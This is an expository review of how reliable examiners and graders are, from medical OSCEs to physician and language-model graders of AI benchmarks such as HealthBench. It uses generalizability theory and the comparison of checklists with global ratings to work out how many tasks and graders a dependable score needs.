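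Adding stations with new examiners should reduce such gaps if a group is strict because it happens to contain several strict individuals, but it will not help if the group's members share a local standard. Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2024), in *Inter-school variations in the standard of examiners’ graduation-level OSCE judgements*, looked for local standards by running the same six-station exam at four UK medical schools. Examiners at every school marked the same films. The average marks of the strictest and most lenient schools differed by 16.3% of the scale, compared with at most 8.8% between two groups at the same school.

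Adjusting for these differences cut failures at one school from nine of 23 students to two, and raised them at another from none to five. This suggests that schools may have their own standards, but each school supplied only 12 or 13 examiners. The exam also did not count toward anyone's degree, so the examiners may have marked differently than they would in a real final.

### Why estimates of stringency vary so widely

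Estimates of how much score variation comes from examiners differ greatly. *A brief peer-assessed OSCE for evaluating undergraduate abdominal ultrasound training* attributes only 7% of the variance to examiners. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* (Faherty, Counihan et al., 2020) cites a communication-skills exam in which examiner stringency accounted for 44% of the variance and student ability for only 10.3%. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* (Chong, Taylor et al., 2017) reports that removing the effect of stringency from that exam would have changed the pass/fail result for 11% of candidates.

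Some of this variation is real, because examiners account for a larger share when candidates are nearly equal. Testing communication probably does not explain the 44% by itself. In PACES, examiners differed only slightly more at the communication stations than at the physical examination stations, and candidates differed more there too.

The examiners' share also depends heavily on what is included in the total variance. *Pass/fail decisions and standards* (Homer, 2022) analyzed 313,593 station scores from PLAB2, an exam for doctors who trained abroad and want to work in the UK. Examiners accounted for 15.9% of the variance, more than the candidates did, and two-thirds remained unexplained. *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs* (Homer, 2023) analyzed the same data after accounting for the overall grade the examiner had given each performance.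 The table compares the results. Its second row excludes the unexplained variance from the 2022 figures, as the PACES analysis did.

| Analysis | Examiners | Candidates | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLAB2, 2022 | 16% | 11% | All variation in station scores |
| PLAB2, 2022, recalculated | 47% | 34% | Consistent differences only |
| PLAB2, 2023 | 34% | 3% | Variation left after accounting for the overall grade |
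| PACES | 12% | 87% | Consistent differences only |
| Communication exam | 44% | 10% | Consistent differences, including those between items on the form |

All three PLAB2 rows describe the same examiners and the same marks. In the 2023 analysis, the overall grade already reflected much of how well the candidate had done, so differences between candidates explained little of the remaining variation and the examiners' share rose. A further 7% came from how widely examiners spread their marks. Some gave very different scores to weak and strong performances, while others gave them similar scores. Average stringency doesn't capture this difference, because two such examiners can have the same average.

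### Reactions to a case and changes over time

The unexplained two-thirds in PLAB2 includes both examiners' reactions to particular performances and candidates doing better at some stations than others. Homer could not separate the two because each candidate visited each station only once.

Chong and colleagues describe several ways an examiner's marks can shift. In the contrast effect, a borderline student gets a lower mark after a strong student than after a weak one. In the halo effect, a good impression of one skill raises the marks for other skills. Time of day may also matter, although the evidence is mixed. In one study, the first student of the day scored about 3% more than the last, while other work suggests that tired examiners notice fewer errors and give higher marks.

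Having graders mark the same work twice measures their inconsistency more directly. In *An Objective Structured Clinical Examination for Medical Student Radiology Clerkships*, five graders marked three cases again after two months. The intraclass correlation between the old and new marks was at least 0.8 for four graders and 0.68 for the fifth. Agreement between different graders ranged from 0.36 to 0.80 across the exam's nine cases. The graders were fairly consistent with themselves, so much of their disagreement with each other was probably not random.

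In the two-site Keele exam, some examiners marked a student in person and later marked a film of the same performance. The average difference was only 0.28 points out of 27, but Yeates and colleagues report an interval from −6.24 to 5.67. In the kind of plot they used, the interval usually covers 95% of individual differences. If it does here, an examiner's two marks for one performance could easily differ by several points. Some of that difference could arise because the camera showed less than the examiner saw in the room.

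### Physicians grading HealthBench responses

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians made about AI responses in HealthBench. Each case paired one response with one criterion, which physicians marked as met or not met. Of the 29,511 cases, 94.1% had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

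This figure covers only the 34 consensus criteria, which physicians had already agreed were important. They might disagree more often about the thousands of other criteria, each written by one physician for one conversation.

Borgohain and Mariathas counted each "met" as 1 and each "not met" as 0, and then divided the variance in these verdicts into three parts:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
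| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's share reflects how strictly each physician graded. Leaving out the votes of seven outliers lowered the dispute rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so the disputes did not come mainly from a few unusual graders. The criterion's share means that responses met some criteria more often than others, not that a few bad criteria caused most of the disputes. When the researchers analyzed disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it.

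### What the 81.8% means

The 81.8% residual combines disagreement between physicians with real differences between responses, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case itself. If two physicians both mark criterion A as met in one response and not met in another, they agree completely. But the difference between the two verdicts is counted in the residual, because neither the physician nor the criterion explains it. Borgohain and Mariathas nevertheless interpret the residual as physicians' reactions to particular cases plus their inconsistency over time, and conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural".

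A rough calculation can separate them. The physicians marked 77% of cases as met, so by chance alone two of them would disagree on about 35% of cases:

chance disagreement = 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354

Chance agreement is therefore 0.646. Since the physicians actually agreed on 77.5% of cases, kappa is:

kappa = (0.775 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646) = 0.36

This agreement is well above chance but far from strong. For comparison, Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials in which two clinicians' diagnoses of major depression agreed with a kappa of 0.28.

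For yes-or-no verdicts like these, kappa is also roughly the share of variance that two graders agree on, here 36%. About 16 percentage points of that come from some criteria being easier to meet than others, and the other 20 or so come from differences between responses that both physicians recognized. Those 20 points are counted in the residual, so only about 61 of its 81.8 points are disagreement. The researchers are right that most of the variation comes from disagreement over individual cases, but the 81.8% figure overstates how much.

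These figures are approximate because the calculation assumes every case had two graders with the same overall tendency to answer "met". It also cannot separate physicians' reactions to a particular case from inconsistency in their own grading, because no physician marked the same case twice. That inconsistency could be substantial. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examining borderline breast biopsies repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

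A benchmark should handle disputes differently depending on whether graders are inconsistent or have good reasons to disagree. *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment* (Edwards, Yeates and colleagues, 2025) describes two views of differences between examiners, one treating them as errors and the other as legitimate differences between experts. Inconsistency is hard to defend on either view, and averaging more verdicts would reduce it. But if two physicians have good reasons for their different verdicts, an average hides their disagreement about what a good answer is.

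### Are physicians more alike than examiners?

Stringency accounts for 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench and 12% in PACES. The lower share in HealthBench doesn't show that its physicians were much more alike than the PACES examiners, because the HealthBench total includes a large residual and the PACES total has none. Without the residual, the physicians' share would be 0.0043 out of 0.0329, or 13%. Even this isn't a fair comparison, because the rest of the variance in HealthBench comes from criteria, while in PACES it comes almost entirely from candidates.

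A more useful comparison is how much a strict grader changes a typical verdict. The square root of 0.0043 is about 0.066, so a HealthBench physician one standard deviation stricter than average would mark about 69% of cases as met, instead of 76%. In PACES, an examiner one standard deviation stricter than average would lower a 76% chance of a pass rather than a fail to about 69%. The match is partly luck, since a PACES mark covers a whole encounter and a HealthBench verdict covers one criterion, but it gives no reason to think the physicians were five times more alike than the examiners.

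### Borderline performances and missing information

Disagreement was most common for middling responses. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of "met" verdicts. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases when this share was below half and 1.9% when it was above 94%. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the same verdicts determine both quality and disagreement. If nearly all verdicts are "met", physicians can disagree on few cases. When the researchers left each case out of its own quality score, quality explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement, down from 8.3%.

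Faherty and colleagues avoided this circularity by choosing the level of each performance in advance. In their experiment, twelve examiners marked films of actors playing a good, an average and a weak student. All 12 gave the good student honors and failed the weak one. The average student received four passes, six borderline results and two fails.

The examiners' scores ranged over 30 percentage points for the good performance and 24 for the average one. They disagreed about whether the average student passed because that student's mean score was close to the pass mark, where a small difference in judgement can change the outcome. A met-or-not-met criterion has a similar threshold. Two physicians may have almost the same opinion of a vague warning about chest pain, yet only one accepts it as telling the patient to call an ambulance.

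There is only weak evidence that training brings graders closer together. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies. Some reported modest improvements in consistency or accuracy, while others found little change or stricter marking. In a 1980 study, 18 examiners marked the same films twice, two months apart. Some had up to two and a half hours of training in between, but it did not significantly improve their agreement. Where training did help, the benefit was clearest for borderline performances.

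Missing information had a clearer association with disputes in HealthBench. Physicians had separately labeled some prompts according to whether they involved uncertainty and, if so, what kind. Reducible uncertainty means that more information would help, such as when a parent asks about a dose without giving the child's weight. Irreducible uncertainty means that medicine has no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared the dispute rates:

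| Type of prompt | Cases in dispute | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible uncertainty | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a dispute are the share of disputed cases divided by the share of undisputed ones. They are 0.39 for prompts with missing or ambiguous information and 0.15 for prompts with no uncertainty, which gives the ratio of 2.55. Real medical uncertainty had almost no effect on the odds, possibly because physicians can agree that a response should admit the uncertainty and can easily check whether it does. But when the child's weight is missing, one physician may accept general advice while another expects the response to ask for the weight first.

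The labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of that variation has other causes. No one added the missing information to a prompt and had physicians grade it again, so the difference could come partly from the criteria that apply to incomplete prompts. Disputes were most common, at 30.0%, in cases about seeking context, where physicians had to judge whether a response had asked for enough information.

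Borgohain and Mariathas had little success in automatically predicting which cases graders would dispute. Accurate predictions would let benchmark developers send only those cases to extra graders. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their best model using features such as response length and the wording of the criterion would identify the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models using a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing.

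## How many tasks and graders does a dependable score need?

A total score can be reliable even when graders disagree about single responses, because averaging many verdicts in an exam or benchmark cancels out some of the errors. Designers can average over more tasks, more graders or both, and the better choice depends on where the errors come from. In clinical exams, most of the errors come from the tasks.

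### Case specificity

In the early 1970s, researchers at Michigan State University and McMaster University observed doctors and students with simulated patients to learn how people solve clinical problems. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) reports that people at every level worked in much the same way, thinking of several possible diagnoses within minutes and then gathering information to test them. Experts just thought of better diagnoses. Success on one problem poorly predicted success on another, with correlations typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

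Researchers call this finding case specificity. A student who has just spent two months on a heart ward may do well at a chest-pain station and badly at the next, where the patient has a rash. According to *Clinical competence* (2007), the finding led researchers to conclude that solving clinical problems depends more on knowledge of the specific field than on a general skill.

Examiners turned out to be a smaller source of error in the OSCE than its designers had expected. Newble (2004), in *Techniques for measuring clinical competence*, explains that checklists made examiners more consistent, and that their remaining inconsistency was minor compared with case specificity, the variation in a candidate's performance from one case to the next. Bloch and Norman (2012), in *Generalizability theory for the perplexed*, put typical reliability at 0.7 to 0.8 between raters and only 0.1 to 0.3 between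 cases. An extra station therefore reduces error more than a second examiner at the same station, and it usually brings a new examiner as well.

It is less clear why performance varies so much between cases. Kreiter and Bergus suggest in *Case Specificity* that some of the variation may be ordinary measurement error. If error accounts for half of the variation in scores at each of two stations, a true correlation of 0.4 between them will appear as only 0.2.

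*How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) analyzes three written exams that 6,342 graduating medical students took in Canada. Each exam had questions on about 35 cases. About 80% of the error variance came from differences between questions within a case, and relatively little came from the cases themselves. For a fixed exam length, reliability was lowest with one question per case (0.541) and highest with two or three (0.579). These results suggest that students' performance is uneven even within a single case, so specialized knowledge of whole cases is a less complete explanation of why their scores vary. They may not carry over to OSCE stations, since the exams were written.

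### How many stations an exam needs

*A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) combined 188 values of Cronbach's alpha from 39 studies. Alpha averaged 0.66 across stations and 0.78 across the items within a station. Items within a station share a case and usually an examiner, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. A high alpha within a station is therefore weak evidence of how a student would do at another station.

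Communication scores were more reliable than clinical scores within stations but less reliable across them. One possible reason is the halo effect, which would raise a student's marks on several communication items at once. Exams with more stations or more examiners per station tended to be more reliable, and Brannick and colleagues recommend using two examiners and many stations. However, the exams also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much a second examiner would improve the reliability of a particular exam.

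The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. If R is the present reliability and the new test is k times as long, then:

new reliability = k × R ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × R)

Rearranging the formula gives the length needed to reach a target:

k = target × (1 − R) ÷ (R × (1 − target))

Raising reliability from 0.66 to 0.80 takes 0.80 × 0.34 ÷ (0.66 × 0.20), or about 2.1 times as many stations. Reaching 0.90 takes about 4.6 times as many. An exam with 10 stations would need 21 to reach 0.80 and 47 to reach 0.90, assuming the new stations are similar to the old ones.

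The formula also works from the reliability of a single case. If scores on any two cases correlate at 0.3, an exam needs 10 cases to reach a reliability of 0.80. If they correlate at 0.1, it needs 36.

*Assessing professional competence* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) gives reliabilities for an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) of 0.54 after one hour of testing, 0.69 after two, 0.82 after four and 0.90 after eight. Newble likewise estimates that an OSCE used alone needs about four to eight hours to be reliable. Exams this long are difficult to run in practice, and one alternative is to combine an OSCE with another kind of test. At Newble's school, a 90-minute OSCE had a reliability of about 0.6, and adding a 90-minute written test raised the whole exam's reliability to 0.8.

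van der Vleuten and Schuwirth conclude that the OSCE owes its reliability mainly to its many short stations, with their different patients and examiners, and much less to its standardized forms. Oral exams based on patient cases were almost as reliable for the same testing time, at 0.50 after one hour and 0.69 after two. Each figure comes from a single study, so small differences between formats mean little. But the comparison suggests that a detailed rubric cannot make up for too few tasks.

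### Separating tasks from graders

The Spearman–Brown formula treats all error alike, so it can't show whether money is better spent on tasks or graders. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates each source of error separately. The simplest version applies when every candidate does every task and every grader marks all the results. Brennan, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000), gives the coefficient for this design, where nt is the number of tasks and nr the number of graders:

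coefficient = candidate variance ÷ (candidate variance + candidate-by-task ÷ nt + candidate-by-grader ÷ nr + residual ÷ (nt × nr))

Like other reliability measures, it runs from 0 to 1. The table explains the four variances and gives each an invented value.

| Variance | What it measures | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Differences between candidates' average performance over all possible tasks and graders | 1 |
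| Candidate-by-task | Candidates doing better on some tasks than others (case specificity) | 4 |
| Candidate-by-grader | Graders consistently favoring different candidates | 0.2 |
| Residual | Reactions to one candidate on one task, inconsistency and other error | 2 |

Examiner stringency does not appear in the formula, because it doesn't change a ranking when the same graders mark everyone.

Suppose the budget covers grading each candidate 20 times. With 20 tasks graded once each, the coefficient is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.67. With 10 tasks graded twice each, it is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.63. The extra tasks help more because the candidate-by-task variance is the largest source of error and only extra tasks reduce it.

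Brennan shows the same effect with real data from a science assessment in California, in which students did five practical tasks and three raters scored each result. The candidate-by-task variance was 0.493, larger than the candidate variance of 0.298, and the candidate-by-rater variance was estimated at zero. The coefficient was 0.73 for five tasks and three raters. It would be 0.82 for 10 tasks and one rater, with 10 gradings per student instead of 15.

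Case specificity can be even stronger in a clinical exam. Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*, analyzed an 18-station final exam that 278 students took in Mexico City. Consistent differences between students made up only 4.8% of the variance in station scores, while 51% came from a combination of different students doing well at different stations and unexplained error. Each station had one examiner, so the 51% also includes examiners' reactions to particular students. The published variances imply a reliability coefficient of about 0.63 for the 18 stations, far below the 0.93 that Trejo-Mejía and colleagues report.

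### When one model marks everything

In the invented example, a single grader contributes 0.2 to the error no matter how many tasks there are. Adding tasks shrinks the other two error terms toward zero, but the coefficient can never exceed 1 ÷ 1.2, or 0.83. This matters for benchmarks such as HealthBench, which has thousands of prompts and one model grader.

| Tasks | Graders per task | Gradings per candidate | Coefficient |
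|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.83 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.91 |

The usual advice from clinical exams therefore reverses for large benchmarks. With these variances, adding tasks helps more than adding a second grader up to 40 gradings per candidate, and less beyond that. OSCEs are usually below this point, whereas HealthBench would be far above it.

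OSCEs also avoid much of the problem by using a different examiner at each station, as van der Vleuten and Schuwirth recommend. In the example, 20 tasks with 20 different graders would give a coefficient of 0.76, compared with 0.67 when one grader marks them all. A benchmark could similarly divide its prompts among several model graders, as long as the same grader marks every candidate's response to a given prompt. Dividing 5,000 prompts between two graders would raise the coefficient from 0.83 to 0.91 without extra grading.

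The limit is lower when the candidates are close together, as they were in HealthBench-Psych. If the candidate variance in the example fell from 1 to 0.1 and the grader's preferences stayed the same, the highest possible coefficient with one grader would be 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or 0.33.

HealthBench always uses GPT-4.1 as its grader, so a developer might not care how other graders would score the models. In generalizability theory, the grader can then be treated as fixed, which makes GPT-4.1's grading tendencies part of what the benchmark measures and raises the coefficient for 5,000 tasks to 0.999. That would support the claim that GPT-4.1 would rank the models the same way on new prompts, but not that another competent grader would produce the same ranking.

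The true limit for HealthBench could be higher or lower than 0.83. To estimate it, researchers would need several graders to mark the same responses from several models. The variance analysis of HealthBench physicians does not estimate this limit because it has no separate term for the model that wrote each response.

### Applying the theory to model graders

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared human and model graders on writing tasks from an American test of Chinese. Thirty college students each wrote two stories based on pictures and two email replies. Two trained human raters and seven language models scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6.

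With two raters and two tasks of each type, the coefficient was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for models. The models differed less than the humans in average stringency, but they disagreed more about which students had done better. The largest gap was in the residual variance, which was 0.31 for stories and 0.40 for emails among the models, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 among the humans.

More tasks improved reliability for both groups, while a third rater added little. A panel of one human and two models was more reliable than three models, but for emails it was less reliable than one human and one model. Song and colleagues attribute this to weighting, since a simple average gives the two models two-thirds of the influence.

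The sample was small, and all seven models are now old, ranging from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 0.71 estimate is for two models drawn from a mixed group, so a carefully chosen pair might have done better. The study is therefore more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about current graders.

A more recent tutorial, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), instead examines how much a score depends on the wording of the grading instructions, the choice of model grader and random variation between runs. All its data are simulated, with three models grading 120 written requests to a professor for more time, five times each under four wordings of the same rubric. The requests are the candidates in this analysis, and there is only one task.

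When the same model graded the responses repeatedly with the same wording, the median agreement between its scores was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the coefficient for a single grading was only 0.74, because another model or wording would have ranked the responses somewhat differently. The table shows how the coefficient changes with more gradings.

| Wordings | Models | Runs of each combination | Gradings per response | Coefficient |
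|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

In Kishore's simulation, repeating a grading five times with the same model helped less than grading once with each of three models, because Kishore chose variances that made disagreement between models the largest source of error. Real graders might behave differently. But repeating a grading can only reduce variation between runs, so high consistency between runs is never enough to show that a score is dependable.

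The coefficient can be high even when all the graders share a bias. Kishore built a preference for longer responses into all three simulated models. Under the theory, this preference counted as a real difference between responses, which raised the coefficient. The models' average scores also correlated at 0.88 with those of simulated human raters, so the usual agreement checks did not reveal the bias. It appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each response.

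### Rankings and fixed standards

A score can be dependable enough to rank models but not to judge one against a fixed standard. Suppose a hospital will use a model only if it scores at least 0.80 on a benchmark. A lenient grader or an easy set of tasks would raise every model's score, leaving the ranking unchanged but allowing a model that deserves 0.75 to pass.

The dependability coefficient accounts for this by adding three terms to the error: the variance in task difficulty divided by nt, the variance in stringency divided by nr, and the variance from graders finding different tasks hard divided by nt × nr. In the invented example, assume that task difficulty has a variance of 3, stringency has a variance of 0.5, and the last term is zero. With 20 tasks and one grader, dependability is 1 ÷ (1.5 + 0.15 + 0.5) = 0.47, compared with 0.67 for ranking. With 5,000 tasks it rises only to 0.59,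 because extra tasks average out differences in difficulty but not the grader's stringency.

The gap is smaller when graders are equally strict. In the California assessment, graders hardly differed in strictness, and dependability with five tasks and three graders was 0.70, compared with 0.73 for ranking. Decisions about individual students were still uncertain. Each task had a maximum score of 4. If the standard were 2, a student graded by one person on eight tasks would need an average of about 2.6 for 95% confidence that they had met it. An average of about 1.4 or less would give 95% confidence that they had not.

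Newble considers a fixed standard usually the most appropriate for a test of competence, because the aim is to determine whether someone is good enough, regardless of how other candidates do. A hospital choosing a model for patients has a similar aim. The physicians who graded HealthBench responses differed enough in strictness that changing the grader could plausibly change whether a model meets such a standard.

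### Ranking models and ranking responses

Researchers using generalizability theory must also decide what they are trying to tell apart. Bloch and Norman call this the object of measurement. A benchmark compares models, so it can average over thousands of prompts. A developer choosing the best of several replies to one prompt is comparing responses, and adding other prompts can't make that comparison more dependable.

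Here, case specificity no longer counts as error. If a model is unusually good at questions about chest pain, its reply to the chest-pain prompt really is better, even if the model is mediocre overall. The invented candidate and candidate-by-task variances therefore both count as real differences and add up to 5. The table compares the coefficients for a single prompt.

| Graders | Ranking models from one prompt | Ranking the responses to that prompt |
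|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ÷ 7.2 = 0.14 | 5 ÷ 7.2 = 0.69 |
| 3 | 1 ÷ 5.73 = 0.17 | 5 ÷ 5.73 = 0.87 |

Extra graders do little to improve a ranking of models based on one prompt, but they make a ranking of responses much more dependable.

Song and colleagues' results show a similar difference. For a single model grader, the coefficient was 0.65 for ranking students' replies to one email, but 0.29 when the same score was used to measure how well students answer emails in general. For human graders, the coefficients were 0.85 and 0.54. A study that reports only how well graders agree on the same responses can therefore make a short test seem much more dependable than it is.

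The 0.69 in the invented example applies to responses from different models. In reinforcement learning, a developer usually compares several responses from the same model, and the real differences between those are likely to be smaller. Unless the grading error were smaller too, the same grader would rank them less dependably.

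## Do checklists measure quality better than an overall judgement?

Adding tasks and graders makes a total score more reliable, but the result also depends on whether graders fill in a checklist or give an overall rating. Medical schools adopted checklists to make marking more objective, since two examiners are more likely to agree on whether a student counted the pulse than on whether the student is competent. But several studies in the 1990s found that overall ratings were at least as reliable as checklists.

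### The case for global ratings

An examiner who has just completed a checklist may base the overall rating on it, so a fair comparison needs examiners who only give a rating. *The risks of thoroughness* (Cunnington, Neville and Norman, 1996) made this comparison in an eight-station clinical exam (OSCE) with 96 medical students. Examiners marked 39 students with detailed checklists and gave the other 57 one overall rating at each station. The two forms were equally reliable between examiners and between stations, and their scores correlated similarly with a multiple-choice test. But all the students were at the same early stage of training, so the study could not show whether scores on either form rise with expertise.

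Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested a wider range of ability by studying 53 surgical residents (doctors in specialist training) with one to six years of experience. The residents operated on models at eight 15-minute stations. At each station, one surgeon completed a checklist and then a global rating, while a second surgeon gave only a global rating.

Cronbach's alpha across stations was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.85 for the global rating alone and 0.89 for the global rating that followed a checklist. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an exam marked with checklists would need 12 stations to be as reliable as one with eight stations marked with global ratings alone. Global ratings were also more closely related to experience. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%. The pattern was very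 similar when the researchers used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations.

In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) tested 14 clerks (medical students on clinical placements), 14 residents and 14 practicing family physicians at two psychiatry stations. The family physicians received the best global ratings but the worst checklist scores.

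The usual explanation is that experts skip steps. An experienced doctor often suspects the right diagnosis within minutes and asks only the questions needed to confirm it, while a student works through a memorized list. If one doctor reaches the diagnosis with eight questions and another with twenty, the second scores higher on a checklist of routine questions. Thoroughness items are poor at separating strong students from weak ones, and they can also rank a slow performance above an efficient one.

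### Later comparisons

A 2015 systematic review pooled results from 45 studies that used both forms in simulations. Most of the studies were on surgery or endoscopy. The table shows the average reliabilities, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Reliability | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Between graders | 0.81 (0.75–0.85) | 0.78 (0.71–0.83) |
| Between stations | 0.69 (0.56–0.77) | 0.80 (0.73–0.85) |
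| Between items on the form | 0.66 (0–0.84) | 0.92 (0.84–0.95) |

Graders agreed about equally well on both forms, so the review supports neither the belief that global ratings are too subjective nor the belief that checklists are unreliable. The two forms also correlated at 0.76. This leaves room for them to measure somewhat different things, but less than it might seem, because graders are not perfectly consistent on either form. If both forms measured exactly the same quality and different graders completed them, the expected correlation would be:

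highest expected correlation = √(0.81 × 0.78) = 0.79

This calculation is rough because the three figures come from different sets of studies. A grader who fills in both forms may also make the same mistake on each, which raises the correlation.

The clearest practical advantage of global ratings was their reliability across stations. An exam marked with checklists would need about 1.8 times as many stations as one marked with global ratings to reach a reliability of 0.80, although the confidence intervals overlap. One likely reason is that a checklist covers the steps of one task, while a global rating also covers qualities that carry over from task to task, such as efficiency and composure. This is an advantage only if the exam is meant to measure those qualities. The high reliability between items may partly reflect a halo effect.

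In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (2015), Read, Bell and colleagues had 12 examiners score the same videos of 12 students. The students did tasks at four stations, such as putting a halter on a cow and suturing skin. Each examiner completed a checklist and then rated six to eight broad aspects of the performance. Half of the examiners had marked OSCEs (objective structured clinical examinations) before.

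| | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, experienced examiners | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Reliability, new examiners | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Variance from students, experienced examiners | 12% | 25% |
| Variance from stations, experienced examiners | 42% | 10% |

Checklist scores depended heavily on the station. At the easiest one, students averaged about 91% of the marks, which left little room to distinguish a good performance from an adequate one. The researchers point out that a student who works quickly and one who fumbles each step until it succeeds can get the same checklist score.

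However, experienced examiners varied more in stringency when they gave global ratings. The published variances imply a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points for global ratings and 4 for checklists, which would matter if the pass mark were fixed. New examiners showed no such difference. All 12 examiners completed the checklist first, so their global ratings may have benefited from a closer look at the performance. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the surgeons in Regehr's study who never saw a checklist still gave more consistent scores across stations.

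### Do experts really do worse on checklists?

Wood and Pugh (2019) questioned how far the Hodges result applies outside psychiatry. They analyzed 27 stations from three rounds of an exam for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. At just one station, global ratings rose with training but checklist scores did not. Both rose equally at 13 stations. They concluded that checklists were as sensitive to training as ratings at most stations, and that examiners should choose a scoring format to suit the exam's purpose.

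This is good evidence that checklists can detect growing expertise. But Wood and Pugh tested only residents, while the family physicians in the earlier study had finished their training. Both results could be correct if checklist scores rise during training and fall later, when doctors begin to take shortcuts.

*Comparison of a dichotomous versus trichotomous checklist for neonatal intubation* (Johnston, Sawyer and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern. The researchers filmed 23 people, from medical students to senior physicians, placing a breathing tube in a mannequin of a newborn. Four specialists marked the videos with a checklist and an overall rating of skill.

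| Successful intubations on real patients | Average checklist score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 |
| 1–29 | 10.0 |
| 30–100 | 13.8 |
| More than 100 | 10.5 |

The most experienced group did well on the overall rating. Johnston and colleagues suggest that these doctors skipped some of the planning and preparation because they could assess the situation quickly. The sample was small and came from one hospital. The specialists may also have guessed from appearance who was senior, which could have raised the overall ratings.

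It is also unclear whether the checklist was wrong. Johnston and colleagues warn that a doctor who skips preparation may not be ready for a difficult intubation, and they recommend standard preparation for everyone. An unnecessary question in a psychiatric interview wastes time, but a usually unnecessary step in an emergency procedure may occasionally save a life. Before researchers conclude from an expert's low score that a checklist is invalid, they need to know whether the skipped steps affect patients.

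Partial credit on a checklist helps someone who does a step imperfectly, but not someone who leaves it out. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* describes a test of heart ultrasound in which both a checklist and a global scale separated 45 physicians by expertise. The paper suggests that the checklist worked well because each item was scored on a five-point scale instead of yes or no. Partial credit did not help in the intubation study, though. On a second version of that study's checklist, with three levels per item, the most experienced group still scored lower than the group below it (22.4 against 27.9 out of 36), and graders agreed slightly less.

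### One score or many from a model grader

Developers face a similar choice with model graders. They can ask for one score, or have the model judge each criterion separately and add up the results. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared five grading methods on four benchmarks that experts had already graded. The "single rubric" method usually did best and, despite its name, resembles a global rating. The model receives the task, the response and a description of each possible score, and returns one number.

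The other four methods were more elaborate. In one, a model rewrote the grading instructions, and in another, software optimized them against artificial examples. The remaining two split the judgement into parts. For essays and harmful requests, a model turned the original scale into a small tree of criteria. For biology questions and a DNA-ordering task, the grader checked items on a list one at a time. The table shows the average error for GPT-4.1, which also grades HealthBench. Error is the distance from the experts' score as a proportion of the scale.

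| Benchmark | What the experts graded | One overall score | Separate criteria or items |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| HarmBench | Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| BioTAQ | Answers about biology techniques | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| TwistDNA | Attempts to order DNA through software | 0.038 | 0.086 |

The report's main figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing stronger models with weaker ones that received the same single-rubric prompts, so it does not measure the advantage of an overall score over a checklist. The comparison in the table is more relevant, but it does not isolate the effect of the scoring format either. On HarmBench, where the gap was largest, a model had written the separate criteria and the researchers had set their weights using artificial examples, so poor criteria or weights could have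 caused the errors.

BioTAQ is a better test because its checklist came from the experts' own scoring guides. Checking the items separately reduced error for the three smaller models and slightly increased it for the two larger ones, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Most of these differences were within the margin of error. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved the most, with its error falling from 0.263 to 0.155. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble handling many criteria at once.

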